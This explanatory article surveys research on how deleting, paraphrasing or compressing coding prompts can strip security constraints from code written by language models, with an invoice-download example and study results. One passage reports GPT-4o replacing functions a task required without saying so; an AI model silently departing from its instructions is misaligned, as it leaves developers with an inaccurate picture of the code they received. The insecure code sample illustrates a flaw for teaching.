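# How small prompt edits can remove security constraints from code written by language models

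## What does a coding prompt have to do with the security of the code?

A language model writes code from a prompt, which is text that a person writes or software assembles to describe what the code should do. In February 2026, 92.6% of programmers used an AI coding assistant at least once a month, according to research by Laura Tacho, a specialist in developer productivity, reported by Infosecurity Magazine. Programmers reword, shorten and mistype their prompts, and some tools now shorten prompts automatically. Such an edit can remove the words that made the generated code safe. The new code usually still runs, so the loss is hard to notice.

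### How a prompt becomes code

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the program is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, but at higher settings the same prompt can produce a different program on each run.

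The code a language model writes depends on all the text that comes before it. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early security study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) pointed out that such a model produces the most likely completion of a text, which may not be the best or safest code. Developers have since trained models much further to follow instructions and pass tests, but the models' output still depends on the surrounding text.

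The effect of a prompt on security is easiest to see in coding agents, which are models equipped with tools to read files, edit them and run commands. An agent adds many of a project's existing files to its prompt. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two settings that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was secure, 91% of the programs from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compiled and withstood a test attack, compared with 42% when it was insecure.

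### Vulnerabilities and constraints

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a program, for instance to read another customer's data. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, gives each type of flaw a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a user as a command. CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a file name from a user lets them reach a file outside the intended folder.

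A security constraint is a condition that code must meet to resist misuse, and a safeguard is the code that enforces it. The constraint applies even if nobody writes it down. Mackenzie Jackson of the security firm Aikido gave Infosecurity Magazine the example of a developer who asks a model for a payment transfer function. The model returns code that updates the balances correctly but accepts negative amounts, which an attacker can exploit. Few developers would think to mention negative amounts in the prompt.

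### The invoice example

The following example is constructed. A developer is building a customer portal with Flask, a Python library for web applications, and needs an endpoint, which is an address on the server that answers one kind of request. The prompt reads:

> Write a Flask endpoint that lets a signed-in user download one of their own invoices by file name, only if the file lies inside the invoices folder.

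Somebody later trims it:

> Write a Flask endpoint to download an invoice by file name.

The short version still names the task, and a colleague might well prefer it. But it omits three constraint-bearing phrases, so called because removing any of them also removes a security constraint.

| Missing phrase | Constraint | Safeguard in the code | Weakness without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "signed-in user" | Authentication: the server must know who is asking | A login check | CWE-306, missing authentication |
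| "their own" | Ownership: the invoice must belong to that person | A lookup by owner | CWE-639, access to other people's records by changing an identifier |
| "only if the file lies inside the invoices folder" | Path restriction: no other file may leave the server | A path check | CWE-22, path traversal |

The full prompt invites code like this:

```python
@app.get("/invoice")
@login_required
def download_invoice():
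    name = request.args["name"]
    Invoice.query.filter_by(owner_id=current_user.id,
                            filename=name).first_or_404()
    path = (INVOICES / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(INVOICES):
        abort(404)
    return send_file(path)
```

The second line turns away anyone who has not signed in. The database query looks for an invoice with that file name and that owner, and stops with a "not found" error if there is none. The code then works out where the file really lies and refuses anything outside the invoices folder. From the short prompt a model can reasonably produce much less:

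```python
@app.get("/invoice")
def download_invoice():
    name = request.args["name"]
    return send_file(INVOICES / name)
```

Anyone on the internet can now fetch any customer's invoice by guessing its file name. A request for `../config.py` reaches outside the folder and may return the application's passwords.

The short prompt does not guarantee this result. A model may add a login check because invoices are plainly private, or it may use Flask's `send_from_directory`, a function that automatically rejects paths outside the folder. Such defaults greatly affect security. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models across five programming languages. On tasks that involve checking a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs, because the Python library requires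 the programmer to name an algorithm.

No library, however, can supply the rule that customers may see only their own invoices. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to rewrite code affected by 150 real vulnerabilities, using specifications that never mentioned security. The agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts where the danger was a memory error, which a local check prevents. The figure was 24.3% for path and file handling, 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for information exposure, where the program has to withhold certain data. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, and rarely secure it when the defence depends on an unstated policy about who may do what.

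Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller commercial test, in which the firm DryRun Security had three agents build two applications from specifications without security guidance. All three agents produced broken access control in both applications, mainly by letting anyone trigger sensitive operations without signing in.

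### Why the loss is silent

Suppose the developer has a functional test, which checks that the code does its job. The test signs in as a customer, requests that customer's invoice and compares the download with the stored file. Both programs pass, because the second returns the right file even though it ignores the sign-in. A test could distinguish them only by making a request that should fail, such as one from a stranger, and someone would have to think to write that test.

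The same thing happens in real projects. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) cites a security fix in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language, that depends on the order of two lines. Swapping them back restores the vulnerability, and every functional test in the project still passes. An edit like this removes the constraint silently, because there is no error message or failed test and the feature works when the developer tries it.

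### Four kinds of edit

The trimmed invoice prompt is an example of deletion, which removes a requirement. A meaning-preserving paraphrase keeps every requirement but words it differently: "Customers who have logged in should be able to fetch an invoice by file name through a Flask endpoint, provided that it belongs to them and sits in the invoices folder." A typing error changes characters by accident, as when "signed-in" becomes "singed-in". In automatic compression, software shortens the prompt, usually to save money or fit a length limit. One form is context compaction, which replaces a long agent session with a shorter summary from which the agent continues.

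Deletions, paraphrases, typing errors and compression can all leave a prompt that looks much like the old one, but they cause different problems. After a deletion, the model has to infer the missing rule from the context. A true paraphrase keeps every rule, so if the code gets worse, the new wording is the cause. A typing error usually leaves the intended word recoverable, although it can produce a different word ("now" for "not"). Compression can delete some requirements and paraphrase others, often without the developer reading the result.

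The evidence also differs by type of edit. The most direct way to test deletion is to remove phrases from prompts and check the resulting code. Testing other edits raises other questions, such as whether a paraphrase kept everything in the original prompt, so a figure for one type of edit cannot be applied to another.

### How researchers measure security

Many studies report a vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs in which a given method of checking finds at least one weakness. The rate therefore depends on the method as well as the programs. A static analyser, such as CodeQL, looks for weaknesses in code without running it. It can check thousands of programs quickly, but it misses insecure code that matches none of its rules and sometimes raises false alarms. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness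 in 18% of the samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74%.

A security test runs the program and attacks it. For path traversal, Sun and colleagues send every relevant application the same set of malicious file names, some encoded to get past simple filters. They count an attack as successful only if the application reveals a planted file or writes outside its folder. A successful attack proves that the flaw exists, but an application that withstands these inputs may still be vulnerable to others.

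Under both methods, a program that does nothing counts as perfectly secure. Newer studies therefore report the secure-and-functional rate, the share of programs that do the task and also pass a security check. This rate is only as reliable as the two sets of tests behind it, which can be too strict or too lax. For example, Endor Labs, a security company that ranks coding agents, leaves some tasks out of its scores because their security tests require details that hardly anyone would guess.

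### How secure generated code is now

Later work most often starts from a figure reported by Pearce and colleagues. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short, unfinished program in which an obvious completion could introduce a known weakness, and had Copilot complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. They chose the scenarios for their risk, so the figure does not measure how much of all Copilot code is insecure. They also checked each program only for the one weakness its scenario targeted, and did not check whether the program worked.

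Models have since become far better at producing working code. *Capability Without Security*, published in July 2026 by the independent researcher Ilya Kabanov, reran two existing benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that these models solved 83% to 95% of 200 coding tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. The models could often name the right defence when asked directly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the gap.

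Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and funded the study. Its web page for the report, *Capability Without Security*, states that Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design and conclusions. The page gives 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, while Lagonsin and Express Computer's *AI writes working code 90% of the time* give it as a share of all answers. The two readings differ by only a few percentage points.

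One of the two benchmarks was SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues built from feature requests in open-source projects with a history of real vulnerabilities (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026). Agents have improved quickly on an extended version run by Endor Labs. Among those tested up to the end of May 2026, the best produced code that was both secure and functional 24.0% of the time, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4% and GPT-6 Astra 34.1%, as Haynes reports. Even so, 57% of the Fable 5.1 patches that passed every functional test left the flaw open to attack.

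Other recent figures vary widely. In the October 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* cites an average pass rate of 62% reported by the security firm Veracode that month, up from 56% in the summer, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scoring highest at 73%.

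Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Wu and colleagues favoured large projects and complicated fixes, and some of their tasks require thousands of lines. Veracode has models fill in a single function, tests for four weaknesses and judges the result with its own static analyser. It left out path manipulation because, according to its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), a model cannot know which file paths are legitimate in a particular application. The invoice request depends on that kind of knowledge, so the lower figures are the better guide to it.

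University researchers have found the same gap as Checkmarx, Endor Labs and Veracode, which have a commercial interest in the problem because they sell security products. Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that in all seven model families they followed, the newest flagship model wrote secure and working code more often than the first one. However, between 13% and 28% of the newest flagships' programs still worked but failed the security test.

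The standard prompts in these benchmarks also contain little or nothing about security. Endor Labs tells agents to follow best practices, and the others leave the subject out. The scores therefore mostly show how secure the models' code is when nobody asks for secure code. In an earlier experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) concludes from this experiment that if the person doesn't state the security requirement, the code ships with whatever security the model provides by default.

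## How much protection does a written security requirement give?

The simplest edit that removes a security constraint deletes a sentence explicitly asking for secure code. Researchers have mostly studied the reverse, comparing code generated from a prompt with no security instruction to code generated after adding one. The difference is an estimate of how much the instruction improves security, and so of how much deleting it would reduce security.

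The most detailed experiment on whole applications found about a third fewer reported problems with a written security requirement, but several experiments on shorter programs found no reliable change.

### One paragraph in 400 applications

The figure of a third comes from *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, by Darko Andročec of the University of Zagreb. He wrote 100 specifications for web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several user roles, and fixed their wording before generating any code. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-5.5), then built each application twice, once from the specification alone and once with a paragraph of mandatory security requirements added. The rest of the prompt was byte-for-byte identical.

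The added paragraph starts with the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of the main risks to web applications. It then names mechanisms, including salted password hashes, secure session cookies, error messages that reveal no internal details, and security headers, which tell the browser what to allow. One sentence requires that users can act only on their own resources, which is similar to the ownership constraint in the invoice example.

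Andročec ran the same set of security tools on all 400 applications. The set consisted of static analysers, tools that compared the installed libraries with lists of known flaws, and tools that sent requests to the running application. After he set aside 832 probable false alarms, 6,721 findings remained. Applications built without the paragraph averaged about 20 findings each, and those built with it averaged 13 or 14.

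He expresses the effect as an incidence-rate ratio. This is the expected number of findings per application with the paragraph divided by the expected number without it, adjusted for agent, programming language and application complexity. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The ratio was 0.65, or 35% fewer findings, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.60 to 0.71. The reduction was about the same for both agents.

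The number of high-severity findings in the code the agents wrote themselves fell by nearly half, from 103 to 54. But most of the overall reduction came from simpler problems, such as missing headers, cookie settings and error pages that reveal too much. An application has only one set of these regardless of its size. That may be why the paragraph cut findings by roughly 40% in the two simpler groups of applications and by 26% to 30% in the two more complex groups, although the data do not firmly establish this difference.

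This is only partly reassuring for the invoice endpoint. A scanner can detect a missing header, but it can't determine which customer owns which invoice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the paragraph improves general security hygiene, but much weaker evidence that it protects a rule specific to one application.

### A larger application with more libraries

The paragraph also led the agents to use more dependencies, which are outside libraries that an application installs. The average number of directly declared dependencies per application rose from 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex CLI. More libraries mean more advisories, the published warnings about known flaws in them. High-severity advisories rose from 198 to 344, so total high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398 even though the agents' own code improved.

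The added libraries were no worse than the others. Andročec compared 86 pairs of applications written for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. The applications written with the paragraph had 2.20 times as many dependencies and 1.79 times as many high-severity advisories. The number of advisories per library stayed level or fell, depending on how he averaged it.

Some of the growth served no purpose. One specification describes a tiny page that greets visitors by the name they type in, and the paragraph requires password hashing and session cookies even there. Twenty of the Node.js specifications describe applications without users or accounts. Of the 38 applications that could be compared, the agents installed a login or session library in 36 with the paragraph and 17 without it. They apparently treated the listed mechanisms as features to build, although several were meant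 only as conditions on existing features.

All the advisories introduced by newly added packages came from three of those packages. Twelve applications met the same requirements with equivalent packages and had no high-severity advisories. Andročec noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so the pattern needs further testing.

The findings came from tools, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of them. The security paragraph also made the prompt longer and more prescriptive, and the experiment didn't compare it with an equally long paragraph about something else. Each agent built each version only once.

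A small sample misled Andročec in an earlier pilot. He checked twelve programs from a single assistant by hand and found no high-severity issues in the versions with security instructions. He revised that conclusion after examining the 400 applications, because the extra libraries brought more high-severity findings in absolute terms.

### Weaker results from other experiments

A much shorter instruction had no measurable benefit in the largest of the other experiments. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, gave 200 programming tasks to five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model solved every task in C, C++, Java and Python under four prompts:

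- the task alone
- the task with a request to write secure code
- the task with a series of steps that includes thinking about security
- the same steps with a list of CWE weaknesses relevant to the task

This produced 16,000 programs, which the researchers checked with the static analyser SonarQube. Two engineers reviewed a subset of its reports. SonarQube found vulnerabilities in 1.5% to 9.5% of the programs, depending on the model, language and prompt. The researchers compared the four prompts separately for each model and language and found no statistically significant differences. With the request for secure code, the number of vulnerable C programs from Mistral's model Codestral fell from 15 to 6 out of 200, but the number of vulnerable Java programs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11 to 16.

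The instructions did affect which weaknesses appeared. In Java, reports of weak or risky cryptography (CWE-327) rose from 23 with the plain task to 40 with the request for secure code, possibly because a model asked for security adds encryption, which gives the analyser more cryptographic code to flag. With the list of weaknesses, the models also wrote about a fifth more lines than with the plain task. Similarly, Andročec's applications included extra login libraries.

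Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, found a similar shift on far more dangerous tasks. They took 424 Python tasks from a dataset of vulnerable code, many of which readily lead to insecure solutions. With a minimal prompt, GPT-4o returned no code for 338 of them. A structured prompt that required code and set style rules cut that number to 44, and the researchers used it as the baseline. They then tested three forms of added security guidance. One named standards such as OWASP, one asked for secure code without naming any standards, and one warned of malicious users.

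Two static analysers, Bandit and CodeQL, checked the programs. The share of GPT-4o's working files with at least one reported weakness fell from 76.3% under the baseline to 72.0% under the warning about malicious users. With about 380 programs per prompt, chance could produce a difference that small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the share fell from 75.0% to 65.0%. But Llama returned usable code for only 274 tasks under the warning, compared with 373 under the baseline. If it declined the riskiest tasks, the share would fall even if the model wrote code no more securely.

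The severity of the problems in GPT-4o's code changed more clearly. High-severity reports fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of Bandit's findings, while low-severity ones rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. GPT-4o less often used functions such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. Command injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run system commands, remained the most common weakness under every prompt.

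Part of this improvement came from departing from the task. Urmi and colleagues read the solutions to 15 random tasks and checked whether the model had replaced or removed an unsafe function that the task explicitly required. GPT-4o did so in 3 of the 15 under the baseline and in 9 or 10 under the security prompts. A developer may well welcome the change, but the model sometimes resolved a conflict between the task and the security instruction without saying so.

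Both of these experiments used models from 2024, but tests on newer models have not settled how much protection a written requirement gives. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 185 Python tasks. The security version of the prompt described the model as "security-conscious" and added one sentence asking it to validate inputs, avoid `eval` and a related function, use Python's secure source of random numbers, clean external data and keep internal details out of error messages.

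The instruction did not significantly change how many tasks any model solved. The number of reports from the static analysers showed no consistent change. Over all the tasks, Bandit's total for GPT-4o fell from 24 to 15, while its low-severity reports for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0 to 20. All seven models wrote longer programs with more branches. On the tasks that every model solved under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 5's average program grew from 18.0 to 35.9 lines. Siddeeq and colleagues note that their benchmark has no security tests for individual tasks, so the code may have become safer in ways that the two analysers cannot detect.

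The extra length can also distort the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 83.8% of tasks when told to prioritise security, compared with 91.4% otherwise. The drop occurred because a limit on answer length cut some programs short, and it disappeared with a higher limit.

### Testing with real attacks and complete programs

In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) attacked the running code instead of relying on static analysis alone. The 392 tasks cover 28 web backends (the server side of an application), each in 14 frameworks. They compared prompts with no security reminder, a general reminder, and an "oracle" reminder that names the weaknesses to avoid. About half of the working backends remained open to attack. According to Andročec's summary of the benchmark, the general reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem in text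 before they answer, but not others.

The oracle reminder is more like a hint about what the test will check than an everyday instruction, because a developer rarely knows exactly which attack the code will face.

A study of browser extensions helps explain why a general request for security can fall short. In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write Chrome extensions from 140 descriptions, with up to 12 attempts at each. Every prompt told the model to make sure the extension worked "correctly and securely". An analyser then checked whether untrusted web pages or other outside senders could reach sensitive functions such as reading cookies.

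Depending on the model, between 18% and 50% of the descriptions led to at least one vulnerable extension. These rates are higher than the rate per attempt because a description counted if any of its 12 attempts was vulnerable. GPT-4o produced 115 vulnerable extensions in 1,680 attempts, or about 7%, but they came from 29% of the descriptions. The general instruction did not prevent these flaws, but the models might have done worse without it, which the experiment did not test.

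Liu and colleagues also tried more specific requirements, such as checking where a message comes from and keeping data away from outside parties. In their published example, the extension manages login cookies for the US patent office's website. Under the general instruction, GPT-4o had written code that accepted requests from outside the extension and sent the cookie back. With the specific requirements, the code listened only for messages from within the extension. The result is plausible and useful, but the researchers support it with only this example and report no rates.

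When Liu and colleagues added detail to the prompts by describing how the original extensions had implemented their features, the vulnerability rate rose for most models, in some cases to 60% or more. The original extensions were vulnerable, so these descriptions may have led the models towards the same flawed design.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

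| Study | Code under test | Security wording | Method of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andročec | 400 web applications | A paragraph of named mechanisms | Static analysers, library checks and scans of the running application | 35% fewer findings |
| Kharma and colleagues | 16,000 solutions to programming tasks | From a request for secure code to a list of weaknesses | SonarQube | No significant change |
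| Urmi and colleagues | Solutions to 424 risky Python tasks | General guidance, with or without named standards | Bandit and CodeQL | Small drop for GPT-4o, uneven drop for Llama |
| Siddeeq and colleagues | Solutions to 185 Python tasks | One sentence of named practices | Bandit and Semgrep | No consistent change |
| *BaxBench* | 392 web backend tasks | A general reminder | Attacks on the running code | Helped reasoning models only |
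| Liu and colleagues | Browser extensions from 140 descriptions | A general instruction in every prompt | Analysis of data flows | Many flaws despite the instruction |

More specific wording does not explain all the results. The prompts from Kharma and colleagues that listed relevant weaknesses did no better than the plain task. Urmi and colleagues found weaknesses in 72.6% of GPT-4o's programs when the prompt named OWASP and other standards, and in 72.5% when it did not. GPT-4o also used `eval` less after a general request, probably because the function is widely known to be unsafe. The browser extension needed a more exact instruction because the right choice depended on who was allowed to send it messages. Specific wording may therefore matter most where general good practice does not determine the answer.

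Small samples explain some of the null results. In the experiment by Kharma and colleagues, a typical comparison used 200 tasks per prompt, and about 5% of the resulting programs, or ten, were vulnerable. An improvement as large as Andročec's would reduce that to six or seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A standard calculation suggests that detecting such a change reliably would take about 2,000 tasks per prompt. Kharma and colleagues warn that their tests may have lacked statistical power.

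Still, their results for all models and languages add up to 4,000 programs per prompt, and the totals show no sign of a benefit. SonarQube found a vulnerability in 4.0% of the programs written from the plain task, 4.4% of those written after a request for secure code and 5.1% of those written with the list of weaknesses. The same 200 tasks recur throughout, so these are not 4,000 independent trials. But if the instructions had cut the rate by a third, the totals should have shown a decrease.

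The choice of analyser matters too. About 63% of Andročec's findings came from scans of the running application, which can detect a missing header or a badly configured cookie. A short program gives a static analyser nothing comparable to detect. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Bandit and Semgrep, the same two analysers Siddeeq and colleagues used, recorded the drop from 103 to 54 high-severity findings in the applications' own code.

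The greater difference is probably how much there was to improve. Semgrep reported only one problem in the 2,590 programs from Siddeeq and colleagues. On the tasks that every model solved, Bandit reported between 8 and 21 findings for each combination of model and prompt, and 12 for the researchers' reference solutions. These counts are already about as low as those for code written by people, so an instruction can hardly reduce them. An agent building a complete web application has more to get wrong, because it has to choose how to handle logins, cookies, headers and errors.

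Andročec makes a similar distinction. He expects a security paragraph to help when an agent builds something new and chooses the defaults, and to help much less when it edits an existing project. He cites SusVibes, a benchmark of existing projects in which hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem. The mixed results from *BaxBench* support his view less clearly, because its backends are also new applications. However, *BaxBench* counts successful attacks, and much of the improvement in Andročec's applications was in weaknesses that would not let an attacker in by themselves.

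The gains for reasoning models in *BaxBench* suggest that newer models may follow security instructions better, but the other evidence shows no clear trend. Siddeeq and colleagues tested old and new models on the same tasks and saw no consistent reduction in either group, although their tasks left little room for one. In the browser-extension study, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did not write safer code than the other models. None of these experiments gave Andročec's paragraph to an older model, so the model's contribution remains uncertain.

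### From adding an instruction to removing one

Deleting the whole paragraph from Andročec's longer prompt leaves exactly his shorter one, so for a new application the effect of the deletion is the inverse of his ratio. Dividing 1 by 0.65 gives about 1.54. On average, an application built after the deletion would therefore have 54% more reported findings, with a range of roughly 41% to 67%.

That estimate does not apply to every deletion. Andročec tested the paragraph as a unit, so his results do not show the effect of removing only the sentence about access control. In an existing project, deleting the instruction also leaves the old safeguards in the files, and the agent can imitate them when it writes new code. An agent that loses an instruction partway through a session may already have acted on it.

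All of these experiments also add security wording to a task that is complete without it, so they cannot measure the effect of deleting a phrase like "their own" from the invoice prompt. That phrase never mentions security, but it is part of the task, and deleting it changes what the developer has asked for.

An average can also hide the damage from one deletion. Losing the ownership check from the invoice endpoint would be serious, but it might add only one finding or none. For the same reason, the null results do not show that a security instruction is safe to delete. Urmi and colleagues read some programs that both of their analysers had passed and found user-controlled database queries and password comparisons whose timing could leak information. An instruction could prevent such flaws without changing the reported numbers.

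A team that tracked only the total number of high-severity findings could mistake the removal of a security requirement for an improvement. Without the security paragraph in Andročec's prompts, that total would drop from 398 to 301 because the agents would install fewer libraries, but high-severity findings in the code the agents wrote would nearly double, from 54 to 103.

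## Which ordinary phrases matter when they are deleted?

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of deleting ordinary phrases, rather than security instructions, from prompts. They deleted one phrase at a time from 150 coding prompts, had three language models write programs from the shortened versions, and scanned the programs for weaknesses. They warn that shortening a prompt can be a security risk, and that the riskiest words to delete are those that tie an action to its conditions, such as "which" and "how".

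The warning is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Most deletions made little difference. The deletions that look dangerous come from small groups of prompts, and the models may well have written insecure code for those tasks however the prompts were worded.

### The 150 prompts

All the prompts come from *LLMSecEval* (Tony, Mutas and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset for testing the security of generated code. Tony and colleagues started with programs that GitHub Copilot had written for the risky scenarios of Pearce and colleagues, and kept the three highest-ranked working programs for each of 54 scenarios. OpenAI's Codex then described each of the 162 programs in English, in at most 100 tokens. Tony and colleagues discarded 12 unusable descriptions, deleted any warnings about vulnerabilities from the rest, and put a request to generate code in front of each one.

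The prompts therefore read like summaries of existing code. One six-sentence prompt describes a web application that redirects visitors to an address supplied in the request. The application first checks the address against a pattern, which, according to the last sentence, accepts any address containing "example.com". An attacker can pass this check by adding "example.com" to the end of a link to a malicious site. The flaw was already in Copilot's program, and the description preserves it. Of the 150 prompts, 85 describe code that Pearce and colleagues had found vulnerable.

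Cicalese and colleagues chose these prompts partly because they contain no explicit security instructions. None names a weakness, but some state security constraints. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reproduces one in which users must be logged in to change their email address. Another requires the program to hash passwords with a random salt, a value that makes identical passwords look different in storage. Other prompts have no security constraint to delete, such as one that only describes a function that takes a name from the web address and opens the image file with that name.

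Deleting a phrase from such a prompt can remove a constraint or an insecure design, though often it removes neither. Deleting the last sentence of the redirect prompt, for example, would remove an insecure design.

### Deleting one phrase at a time

Cicalese and colleagues chose what to delete using a parser, a program that divides a sentence into a tree of nested phrases. A constituent is any unbroken stretch of words under a single branching point of the tree. Each variant γ is the original prompt φ with one constituent θ deleted and nothing else changed, written γ = φ − θ.

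The parser gives each constituent a label from the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme for marking English grammar. Nine of the labels cover most ordinary phrases:

| Label | Type of phrase | Everyday sentence | Words with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Noun phrase | The red bus is late. | The red bus |
| VP | Verb phrase | Anna locked the door. | locked the door |
| PP | Prepositional phrase | The keys are in the drawer. | in the drawer |
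| ADJP | Adjective phrase | The soup is very hot. | very hot |
| ADVP | Adverb phrase | He drives carefully. | carefully |
| S | Clause | I think the shop is shut. | the shop is shut |
| SBAR | Clause with its linking word | Take a coat if it rains. | if it rains |
| WHNP | Question or relative word for a person or thing | I know the man who has the key. | who |
| WHADVP | Question or relative word for a time, place, manner or reason | Call me when you arrive. | when |

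The other nine are rarer: WHPP ("to whom"), WHADJP ("how tall"), QP for quantities ("more than twenty"), CONJP for longer linking phrases ("as well as"), PRT for particles ("up" in "clean up"), PRN for asides in brackets, INTJ for exclamations ("oh"), LST for list numbers, and FRAG for incomplete sentences ("Not today").

One of the prompts begins "The upload_image() function is called when the user uploads an image." Deleting the WHADVP removes only the word "when". The sentence becomes ungrammatical, but a reader can still guess what it means. Deleting the SBAR removes "when the user uploads an image", and with it the information about what triggers the function.

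Cicalese and colleagues also recorded the size and position of each deletion. A minimal deletion removes only the phrase, a chunk deletion removes the largest phrase of the same type that contains it, and a clause deletion removes the smallest clause that contains it. In "Tell me if the lid of the jar is loose", the minimal noun phrase could be "the jar", the chunk "the lid of the jar" and the clause "the lid of the jar is loose". The position is the number of the sentence containing the deletion, counting from zero.

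### From variants to risk ratios

The 150 prompts yielded 4,320 variants, an average of about 29 each. Cicalese and colleagues gave every original and variant to Qwen 2.5, Phi-4 and Athene-V2, and requested programs in C, Java and Python. In July 2025, these were the three highest-ranked open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on a coding leaderboard. With one program per prompt, language and model, the total was 40,230 programs.

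The researchers gave the models a standing instruction to return only complete, runnable code. They installed the publicly available libraries that each program needed, then ran the static analyser CodeQL with its default rules. They counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL reported any weakness, even one unrelated to the deleted phrase.

They then grouped the variants by phrase type, position and size, and analysed each grouping in two stages. The first stage used a chi-squared test to check whether vulnerability rates differed between the groups by more than chance. If they did, the second stage used Barnard's exact test, which suits small counts, to compare each group with all the other variants combined. The researchers adjusted for the number of tests at both stages, because when many comparisons are made, some will look significant by chance. The risk ratio gives the size of each difference.

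CodeQL found a weakness in 85.19% of the Python programs that Qwen wrote after a wh-adverb phrase (WHADVP), such as "when" or "how", was deleted from the prompt. The paper gives no counts for the groups, but 85.19% fits 23 of 27 programs, and the rates for Phi-4 (77.78%) and Athene (70.37%) fit 21 and 19 of 27. If 23 of Qwen's 1,964 vulnerable Python variants belong to this group, 1,941 of the other 4,293 variants were vulnerable, or 45.2%. Dividing 85.19 by 45.2 gives 1.88, which matches the published risk ratio.

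The group sizes given below are inferences of this kind. Cicalese and colleagues have released their data, which could confirm them.

### Phrase types

The type of phrase mattered most in Python. The table shows the share of Python variants that were vulnerable after each kind of deletion.

| Deleted phrase | Number of variants (inferred) | Qwen | Phi-4 | Athene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHADVP ("when", "how") | 27 | 85% | 78% | 70% |
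| WHNP ("who", "which") | 91 | 55% | 57% | 47% |
| ADJP ("very hot") | 50 | 54% | 54% | 44% |
| SBAR ("if it rains") | 287 | 51% | 52% | 43% |
| All variants | 4,320 | 45% | 45% | 39% |

Only the WHADVP group differed significantly from the other variants in all three models, with risk ratios of 1.88 for Qwen, 1.80 for Athene and 1.73 for Phi-4. Deleting a verb phrase was weakly but significantly associated with vulnerable code for Qwen (1.12) and Phi-4 (1.15). The other raised rates in the table were not individually significant.

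In Java, phrase type made no significant difference for any model. In C, CodeQL flagged only 14 to 21 of the more than 4,200 variants it analysed for each model, too few for a reliable test.

Cicalese and colleagues explain the Python results by what each type of phrase can express. A WHNP or WHADVP connects a thing to the rule that applies to it, an SBAR can hold a condition such as "only if", a verb phrase can hold an action such as "validate", and an adjective phrase can hold a qualifier such as "authorized". But these labels describe only grammar. "Prints a greeting" is also a verb phrase, and deleting it removes no protection. The researchers did not separate deleted phrases that stated a security constraint from those that did not, so their rates combine both.

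### Position and size

Position had the strongest association with vulnerability, but the pattern differed between languages. In Python, the rate was higher the later the deletion fell:

| Sentence with the deletion | Number of variants (inferred) | Qwen | Phi-4 | Athene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 543 | 57% | 55% | 49% |
| Third | 420 | 70% | 72% | 69% |
| Fourth | 207 | 75% | 71% | 67% |
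| Fifth | 66 | 85% | 80% | 71% |
| Sixth | 22 | 100% | 100% | 86% |

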